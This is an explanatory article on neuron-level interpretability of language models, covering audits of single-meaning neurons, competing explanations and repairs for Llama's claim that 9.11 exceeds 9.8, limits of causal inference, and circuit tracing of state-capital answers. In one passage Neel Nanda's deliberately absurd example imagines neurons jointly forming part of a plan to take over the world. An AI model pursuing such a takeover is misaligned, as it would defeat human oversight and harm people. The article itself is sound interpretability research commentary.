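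For language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's responses branch out during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and finally also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Knowing its history makes the combination understandable, but anyone explaining an output still has to find out which branch was active.

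### What a neuron adds to the output

The audit mostly concerns what makes a neuron active. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap are both at Anthropic, Shone through its Fellows Program.

To read a neuron's contribution they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced a few months before. The J-lens starts from a simple measurement. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves in response. Averaged over many prompts and positions, these responses form a matrix J. If w is the fixed list of numbers that a neuron adds to the stream, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn the stream into scores for tokens, then

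token scores = U · J · w

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron tends to promote. When its activation is negative, the neuron adds −w, so it tends to promote the lowest-scoring tokens instead. Because J is an average over many texts, the scores show the neuron's typical effect, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt. Shone and Dunlap therefore also checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

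One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, which have little in common, but it has one clear function if judged by its output. The label that Choi and colleagues' method produced for it describes only the inputs and doesn't mention John.

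Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so one description of the output can apply across much of the model. The main result covers only concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, and it can contribute the same concept for unrelated reasons, as the John neuron does. The finding therefore complements Cammarata's audit but does not confirm its 90% figure.

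### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

In a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. For each neuron, they traced both which earlier neurons drove its activation and how later neurons used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

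They also had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But the share of its picks that are right also depends on how rarely the neuron activates, as with the weekday neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the active passages and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 passages, it will correctly pick 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick 495 of the others, so fewer than one in six of its picks will be right.

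A harder test used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then put the simulated activations in its place. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Both results go beyond naming what top excerpts have in common, and the simulation test measures whether a description captures something the model uses.

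The study also gives a reason to concentrate on strong activations. On each run, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. But this is an average over a lot of text, so it can hide a large effect on a few outputs, and people tend to ask about odd outputs.

### Objections and replies

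News reports often set the 90% beside the figure of 1.7% from 2023, as if the share of understandable neurons had risen about fiftyfold. The numbers count different things:

| Result | Model | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 0 out of 14 (2023) | small one-layer language model | points on a rubric, with 0 where the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron |
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | neurons that were interpretable by the most generous measure in OpenAI's labelling project |
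| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles with one main job |

The 70% figure, which Hindustan Times reports, is Cammarata's estimate for the model used in 2023, so a difference between models can't explain the rise from 1.7%. Chance can't explain it either, because a random sample of 500 should be within about four percentage points of the true share. That leaves a mixture of better tools and an easier standard. The old method depended on GPT-4 finding a short label from which a simulator could predict activations, so a neuron with one clear theme could fail because of a bad label. A neuron could pass the new test even if nobody can predict its activations well. To work out how much of the rise comes from each, people would have to apply both standards to the same neurons.

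Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The essay partly answers the objection by treating the exact percentage as unimportant. It argues that why things share a neuron matters more, and that related meanings are far less troubling than arbitrary ones. This is a fair reply if the dispute is about how networks learn, but it helps less in explaining a single output. If the Trump neuron is weakly active on a message about a red hat, the label "Donald Trump" will mislead an engineer, even if the link between the two is sensible.

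Another problem is that both Goodfire pieces draw their conclusions from particular collections of prompts and documents, as the blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out. The post suggests also trying gibberish, malicious prompts, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The texts that Goodfire's agents wrote don't rule out a second meaning that only other kinds of input would reveal, because the agents were looking for stronger examples of a meaning they already knew.

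Even a correct account of each neuron on its own might miss what neurons do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it raises the practical question of whether the meanings of the parts add up to the meaning of the whole. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an otherwise hopeful essay about the work, acknowledges that Cammarata may be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means.

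Clean neurons can be useful before anyone settles this question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Explaining an output takes more than detection, which needs only a neuron that is reliably active on the right kind of text. Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe a whole model through its components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

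### If every neuron had one clear meaning

Suppose the optimistic view is completely right, and an engineer has a correct, one-line meaning for every neuron in a model. The model has answered "Tuesday" when the right answer was "Wednesday", and the engineer wants to know why. If the neurons' effects simply add up, the lead of "Tuesday" over "Wednesday" on an input x is

lead(x) = a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + … + c

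Here aₖ(x) is the activation of neuron k, dₖ is how much each unit of that activation raises the score of "Tuesday" relative to "Wednesday", and c covers everything else. From a list of meanings, the engineer can learn roughly what makes each aₖ(x) large and which words each neuron promotes, but not the values of aₖ(x), dₖ or c.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, each with a separate activation at every token, so a 20-token prompt produces about 9.2 million activations. Discarding the weakest 92.2%, as Tigges and colleagues did in their model, would still leave about 700,000, and the strongest of these may be irrelevant to why the model wrongly answered "Tuesday". *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that the weekdays share a core set of neurons, and that a few neurons exclusive to each day promote or suppress that day. A core neuron can therefore be highly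 active without adding to the lead of "Tuesday" over the correct day. The most active neurons would mostly represent "weekday", as they would if the model had answered correctly. Attribution and ablation can narrow the list. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons chosen by attribution can be enough to control one behaviour.

**How they combined.** *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Three paths contribute to the score of each possible next token: one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the MLP. None of them ranks "E" first. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" wins because all three give it a fairly high score. With invented numbers, the arithmetic could look like this:

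| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention | 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| MLP | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Describing each path by the token it promotes most would produce three accurate descriptions that don't explain "E". Large connections can mislead in the same way. In the real model, the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths normally outweigh this connection, so it has little effect on the output. Unhelpful connections remained even though the study replaced the model's neurons with more interpretable features before examining most of its connections.

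An engineer can know that a neuron contributed to an answer without knowing what change to the input would alter that answer. Suppose a model correctly names John as the author of the fourth Gospel, and an engineer finds that the John neuron contributed. "This neuron adds John" nearly restates the output. It doesn't show whether the model relied on "fourth", on "Gospel" or on another part of the question, or whether it would answer "Luke" if asked about the third Gospel. Switching the neuron off may not help either, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the engineer may be able to trace how the model reaches a fact, but would have to follow several paths to do so.

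A counterfactual test with "third" in place of "fourth" would show more directly what the answer depends on. testingthewaters proposes that any explanation from the inside should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt. The John neuron might meet this standard if the engineer, knowing the neuron's other use, tried a question that mentions both the Gospel and password cracking, and the model gave a wrong answer that nobody would have expected from the wording alone.

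## Why a model said 9.11 is bigger than 9.8: two repairs and several explanations

Engineers usually start from a wrong answer and trace it back to the neurons. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (July 2024) reported that several chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had trouble telling whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the same kind of mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. Anyone can download that model, so researchers could look for the cause inside it. Two groups of experiments corrected the error by changing different parts of the model, and each correction came with its own explanation.

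### The Bible-verse repair

In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce published *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*, which demonstrates a tool for examining Llama's neurons. Monitor finds neurons that are active on a prompt or have high attribution for the answer, and shows each neuron's machine-written label. It also groups related labels into clusters and flags those that look out of place. A user can type in a concept, and Monitor strengthens or weakens the neurons whose labels match it.

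When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, Llama answered 9.11. Monitor showed clusters of neurons labelled for the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Americans write September 11 as 9/11, gravity accelerates falling objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 could be chapter and verse. The Bible association might also explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off suspect neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

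They then tested the repair on 1,280 comparison questions:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 chosen at random | 54–57% |
| 500 labelled for Bible verses | 76% |
| A combined set covering several suspect concepts | 79% or 77% |

The write-up gives both figures for the combined set. Either way, the set did barely better than the Bible-verse neurons alone.

Chance can't explain the rise from 55% to 76%. With 1,280 questions, the standard error of the first figure is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,280), or about 1.4 percentage points. The number of correct answers went from about 704 to 973, so zeroing the neurons corrected at least 269 errors. (It may have corrected more and introduced some new ones.)

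The random neurons are a weak comparison, though. Most neurons are barely active on any one prompt, so zeroing 500 at random changes little, whereas the Bible-verse neurons may be active whenever a prompt contains two numbers separated by a dot. The comparison rules out that zeroing any 500 neurons would help, but to show that the biblical meaning matters, researchers would need to zero 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have unrelated labels.

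Meng and colleagues did not claim to know the cause, but they suggested three possibilities. The model might be "distracted" by too many active concepts, in which case silencing almost any active group could help. The neurons might be polysemantic, so that zeroing them removes something other than Bible verses. This is a serious possibility, since Choi and colleagues had found "bible" neurons that were active on non-biblical text. The result might also be overfitted to the cases examined, so it might not carry over to others. Steinhardt was less cautious in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, the abstract of a talk two months later, which listed the 9.8 error among the behaviours that Monitor had helped the team "understand".

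A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, describes a similar repair. Llama said there were no r's in "berry". The reader found active clusters about currency and Indian cities, suppressed them, and Llama correctly counted two. "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, so here too the clusters suggest a plausible explanation for the error. But this was one question with only a few plausible answers, and many other changes to the model's activations might have produced the right one.

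### Copying attention from a prompt that works

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama's answer depends on the text around the question. Llama answered 9.11 when the question appeared between "Q:" and "A:", and usually did so in its official chat format too. It answered 9.8 when Sandoval dropped the "Q:" and put "Answer:" at the end. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes GPT-5, a newer model, also giving different results for x in 10.9 = x + 10.11, depending on which mode of Microsoft 365 the user chose.

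Sandoval's repair is a form of activation patching. Each of Llama's 32 layers has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. Sandoval copied the output of the heads in layer 10 from a run on the prompt that works into a run on the "Q:" prompt, and Llama then answered 9.8. The reverse copy, from the failing run into the successful one, made Llama answer 9.11. Copying the attention output of layer 9 or 11 did not correct the error, and copying whole layers produced gibberish.

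Sandoval concludes that the failing format strengthens the features that detect it, and that these override the features that compare numbers. Sandoval also reports that only even-numbered heads help repair the error, and that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough.

The evidence is much thinner than the numbers suggest. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%. But the model always picked its most likely next token (a setting called temperature 0), and the random seed was fixed, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time. If n independent trials all succeed, the lowest success rate p that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

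pⁿ = 0.05

The value of p is 0.997 for n = 1,000 and 0.05 for n = 1. The second figure is more realistic, because repeating a deterministic calculation 1,000 times is close to doing it once.

Trying different numbers would be more informative, and Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | Format that works for 9.8 and 9.11 | "Q:" format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | worked |
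| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | failed |

The paper counts this as success on 80% of the pairs. But only two pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of them. For 10.9 and 10.11, Llama's answer was unclear even in the better format, so there may have been no correct run to copy from.

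Other details in the paper are inconsistent. Sandoval writes in the introduction that the repair needs all 32 heads, but in a later section that eight are enough. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take 2 × (2¹⁶ − 1) × 50, or about 6.6 million runs, but the reported computing time is only four to five hours in total. An appendix even lists the "Q:" prompt as the one that works. Anyone who wants to rely on the result about even and odd heads should reproduce it first.

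Related work does not support a difference between odd- and even-numbered heads as a general rule. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied how several models compare four-digit whole numbers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a close relative of Sandoval's model, no small group of heads clearly stood out. The ten heads with the largest effects were half odd-numbered and half even-numbered, and none was in layer 10. This was a different task, which the model got right 98% of the time, so the result does not rule out a special role for layer 10 in the decimal error.

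Sandoval also tried to correct the error by shifting eight neurons that were more active in the failing format towards their values in a correct run. This did not change the answer. Sandoval takes this as evidence of "irremediable entanglement", meaning that right and wrong answers depend on the same neurons. A simpler explanation is that these eight neurons had little to do with the error. One had an activation of 1.68 in the working format and 1.80 in the failing one, and most of the others differed even less. The failure does not contradict Transluce's result, because Transluce zeroed 500 neurons rather than shifting eight.

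The attention repair needs a run in which Llama already answers correctly, so an engineer could just use the prompt from that run instead. TechNode describes an equally simple fix for ChatGPT and another chatbot, Kimi, which both corrected their answers when users added "in terms of numerical value".

### Explanations from the way models read numbers

Other explanations trace the error to how models split up and represent numbers. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes it to tokenization. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and picks 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9. Ni presents this as the mechanism but does not test it with an intervention.

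Llama's behaviour suggests that tokens are at most part of the cause. The number tokens are the same in both of Sandoval's formats, but Llama's answers differ. The token account also predicts errors on the three pairs that Llama got right in both formats, because 12 is more than 7, 85 more than 9, and 25 more than 4.

Sandoval also points to research by Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They trained probes to read each digit of a number from a model's activations, as a point on a circle:

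circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The digits 0 to 9 are therefore 36 degrees apart on a circle. The probes read every digit correctly for about 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B. When Levy and Geva used a single circle with 2,000 positions to read the whole number at once, they succeeded less than 1% of the time.

They also tested whether the model uses these circles. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle changes it by five, so moving the middle digit of 375 should produce 325. They made such changes while Llama completed sums like "375 + 0 =". Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. When they changed the number's overall value instead, Llama gave the intended result less than 1% of the time. This is causal evidence for digit-by-digit representation, though the low rate of exact results suggests the model also stores the number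 in other ways.

Representing numbers by their digits does not by itself explain the decimal error. Comparing 9.8 with 9.11 digit by digit gives 9 = 9 and then 8 > 1, so 9.8 is correctly the larger number. The model has to do something more to get the wrong answer, such as treating the digits after the point as the whole numbers 8 and 11. Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions for future work.

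Another possibility is that the model compares the numbers correctly but then gives the wrong answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct identified the larger number 95% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 55% of the time. The paper did not test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. It also found that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so the error with 9.8 and 9.11 may have a different cause.

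The blog post *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion about Google's Gemma 2 2B and adds another repair. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is 9.11 > 9.8?". When the two decimals had different lengths, Gemma was right on every question whose answer was yes but on only 15% of those whose answer was no. This strong bias towards "yes", rather than guessing, explains its overall accuracy of about 58%. Zeroing about 50 of the 9,216 neurons in the last layer raised accuracy, including on questions not used to choose those neurons.

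The post concludes that the last layer corrupts a good comparison. But its method selected neurons that pushed towards wrong answers, and on decimals the wrong answer was always "yes". Removing them may have weakened a bias towards "yes" without improving the comparison. Llama's 55% accuracy in Transluce's test could also hide a bias, for instance towards the longer number, so anyone repeating the test should report accuracy separately for each kind of question.

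### From repair to cause

Each repair invites the conclusion that the part removed or replaced was the cause. For the Bible-verse neurons, the argument goes like this:

1. Llama answered 9.11.
2. With the Bible-verse neurons at zero, Llama answered 9.8.
3. The two runs were otherwise the same.
4. Therefore, the wrong answer depended on those neurons.
5. Those neurons represent Bible verses.
6. Therefore, Llama answered 9.11 because it treated the numbers as Bible verses.

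Step 4 follows from the first three, but it claims less than it may seem to. Suppose four influences determine how far the score of "9.11" is ahead of the score of "9.8". With invented numbers, comparing the values contributes −4, a preference for longer numbers contributes 2.5, verse neurons contribute 1, and date neurons contribute 1:

| Removed | Lead of "9.11" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 9.11 |
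| Verse neurons | −0.5 | 9.8 |
| Date neurons | −0.5 | 9.8 |
| Preference for longer numbers | −2 | 9.8 |

Three engineers could each remove a different influence, see the model give the right answer, and report a different cause. Each would have shown that the error depended on the influence they removed, but not that it was the only cause. The verse neurons, for example, supply only 1 of the 4.5 points in favour of 9.11.

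A repair also doesn't have to remove a cause. In this example, anything that lowers the lead by more than 0.5 will correct the answer, including a boost to an unrelated neuron that favours whichever number comes first. Similarly, aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Doctors can still learn about causes by comparing treatments. If antacids relieve a patient's chest pain and a heart drug doesn't, heartburn becomes more likely. That comparison helps distinguish between two plausible causes, whereas zeroing random neurons only helps distinguish the Bible-verse account from the idea that any damage would correct the answer.

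Step 5 relies on the labels, but neurons with similar labels may have something else in common. Perhaps these neurons respond to any pair of numbers separated by punctuation.

Even if the labels are right, step 6 doesn't follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does to produce that behaviour, and several roles may fit the same result. The verse neurons might supply the order of verses, add to a general preference for longer numbers, or interfere with a comparison that would otherwise come out right. Zeroing them could correct the answer in all three cases.

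The size of an effect can mislead too, because the rest of the network reacts to the change. Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden change also disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one. Backups in language models cause the opposite problem. They hide part of an ablation's effect, and how much they hide varies from input to input.

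### Tests that would separate the explanations

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part of a model is supposed to do and working out what else would be true if it did that. Simple versions of the explanations for the decimal error make different predictions about new numbers. September has 30 days, so 9.45 cannot be a date, but it can be a Bible verse. The longest chapter in the Bible has 176 verses, so 9.450 cannot be a date or a verse.

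| Llama treats the numbers as | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 or 9.45 | 9.8 or 9.450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates | wrong | right | right |
| Bible verses | wrong | wrong | right |
| whole numbers after the point | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Sandoval's small set of pairs counts against all three explanations in this simple form. Both 8.12 and 3.25 could be dates or verses, and 12 and 25 are larger than the 7 and 4 they were compared with, yet Llama got both pairs right. The model may give the wrong answer only when several influences combine, as in the invented example.

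Another experiment could measure the verse neurons during Sandoval's repair to show whether the two repairs act on the same process. Layer 10 comes before most of Llama's neurons, so its attention output might activate the verse neurons in later layers. In that case, Sandoval's repair should make those neurons less active. If they stay just as active while the answer changes to 9.8, the repair must work in some other way.

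Several explanations may remain even after more testing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

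Many of these explanations contradict each other about the intermediate steps. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both formulas always give the same output, so checking outputs can't show which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues therefore also tested the intermediate steps. They changed values at each step of two candidate formulas and checked whether the same changes inside the network had the same effects. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to the network's neurons.

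The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number. These results show that more than one explanation can pass a strict causal test, but not how many would fit Llama's decimal error, because language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks.

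Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. An engineer who wants more right answers on Transluce's 1,280 questions can zero the verse neurons without knowing what they do. But the choice of explanation matters if the engineer's company wants to know whether the error will also affect prices or drug doses. A model that confuses decimals with Bible verses may handle "9.11 mg" correctly, while one that reads the digits after the point as a whole number probably won't.

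The explanation also affects which side effects to look for. 16x Eval notes that software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. If the "Bible verse" neurons represent any numbering in which 11 comes after 9, zeroing them might fix decimal comparisons but break the ordering of software versions.

### What an engineer could write in a bug report

An engineer who had reproduced Transluce's test and Sandoval's result for the two prompts should not write that Llama "confused the numbers with Bible verses". A truthful report could say:

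Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes picks the smaller of two decimals when asked which is bigger. At temperature 0, it says that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the question is between "Q:" and "A:", but answers correctly if we remove "Q:" and end the prompt with "Answer:". On 1,280 comparison questions, the model was right 55% of the time. Zeroing 500 neurons labelled for Bible verses raised this to 76%, while zeroing 500 random neurons left it at 54–57%. We don't know what the labelled neurons contribute to the error. Their labels suggest that the model may treat decimals as chapter and verse, but we have not tested this against other explanations. The neuron change isn't ready to ship, because we haven't checked how it affects software versions, dates, Bible references and general performance. The "Answer:" prompt is a workaround for 9.8 and 9.11 only, and it gave an unclear answer for 10.9 and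 10.11. Where the result matters, ordinary code is a safer way to compare the numbers.

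## Tracing how a model names a state capital

The decimal repairs changed Llama's answer without showing the steps that led to it. Circuit researchers try to recover such steps. Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could do the same, or it could have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin in training. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

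### Anthropic's attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They considered its neurons too polysemantic to trace directly, so they used the method of a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a "replacement model" with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Like an SAE's features, these are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, the researchers copied Haiku's attention patterns into the replacement model and added "error nodes" to make up any remaining difference from Haiku. The size of the error nodes indicates how much the features leave out.

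An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the features that contributed to the token, and its edges show how strongly each feature acted on the others. The researchers removed the weak nodes, read text that activated the rest, and sorted related features by hand into groups called supernodes. Simplified in this way, the Dallas graph has four main connections:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
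- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features raise the score of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

The graph therefore contains both the two-step route and the shortcut.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features in Haiku to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku output something other than a capital. Some of the agreement between features was guaranteed because the intervention held earlier layers at fixed values, so the researchers give most weight to the changes in Haiku's output.

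The most convincing test swapped one state for another. The researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would also produce "Sacramento", but it would do so even in a model that had memorised a capital for each city. Swapping the state features left "Dallas" in the prompt, so any memorised link from city to capital still favoured "Austin". The changed answer shows that the state features can outweigh such a link, but not how much the link normally contributes. Swaps to places other than US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

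Anthropic (2025) released tools in May 2025 for tracing open models in the same way, with an interface on Neuronpedia. In Neuronpedia's demonstration, suppressing the model's "capital" step on the Dallas prompt changed its answer to "Texas".

### How to find a circuit of neurons

Training 30 million features is expensive, and the error nodes remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues asked whether the model's own neurons would do instead. They find a circuit in four steps:

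1. Choose a number that measures the output. For "The parents", this could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Score every neuron by its estimated contribution to that number.
3. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores.
4. Set all the other neurons to their average values over a set of inputs, run the model, and measure the output again.

They scored the neurons using pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". A neuron's score is the attribution defined earlier, but with the difference between its activations on the two inputs in place of its activation. If the neuron has an activation of 5 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, it scores (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8.

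An ordinary gradient can mislead, as the attention weights described earlier show, so Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which treats the curved parts of the calculation as fixed multipliers when it computes the gradient. A Llama neuron's activation then becomes s · g · u, where s is fixed and g and u are the two weighted sums. RelP also halves the gradient at each such product, because multiplying each sum by its full gradient would count the activation twice. For example, if s = 1, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 6, but the credit would be 2 × 3 for g and 3 × 2 for u, or 12 in total. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6. RelP needs only one backward pass through the model, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for Integrated Gradients.

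### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores show whether the chosen neurons do the work. Let m be the output measure averaged over the test inputs, and let "rest" stand for all the neurons outside the circuit. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

The words in brackets show which neurons keep their real activations, while the others stay at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour without the rest. Its completeness is 0, because the rest can't produce any of the behaviour without the circuit. (The name is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit.)

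Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Neurons with their real activations | Lead of "are" over "is" |
|---|---|
| all | 4.00 |
| circuit only | 3.65 |
| rest only | 0.85 |
| none | 0.50 |

Faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.50) / (4.00 − 0.50) = 0.90, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.50) / (4.00 − 0.50) = 0.10. The circuit restores 90% of the lead that the neurons provide, and the neurons outside the circuit restore 10% without it.

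The completeness score detects the backup problem in the earlier example, where the output is the larger of neurons C and D. If both average 0, a circuit containing only C has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because D produces the whole output when C is off. Adding D to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

### Results on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence that require a verb to agree with its subject. Some are as short as "The parents". Others put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each kind, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

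About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, even when each neuron is counted once rather than once per token. The test left the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons do not produce this result alone.

Earlier studies had concluded that neurons made poor circuits, partly because they measured the MLP's outputs, the shorter list of numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than neuron activations. Each output number mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer, whereas an activation belongs to one neuron. When Arora and colleagues used activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller at similar scores. RelP then closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

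A small circuit can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between neurons instead of the neurons themselves, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The machine-written labels can also make a circuit harder to understand. One important neuron is active on plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task, but the label for its positive pole begins "words indicating qualities or categories". The researchers noticed the plural pattern by reading the text that activated the neuron.

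### Dallas again, with neurons

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced each answer from the five highest next-token logits. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, except for 12 that appeared in every task. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match Anthropic's, although Anthropic studied a different model and used trained features instead of neurons.

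Steering gave further support. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed Llama's top answer, usually as expected from the group's name. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states. The researchers did not report swapping in another state's neurons, so the Texas-to-California result applies only to Haiku.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. An engineer who saw Llama answer "Texas" to such a question would have good reason to check this neuron.

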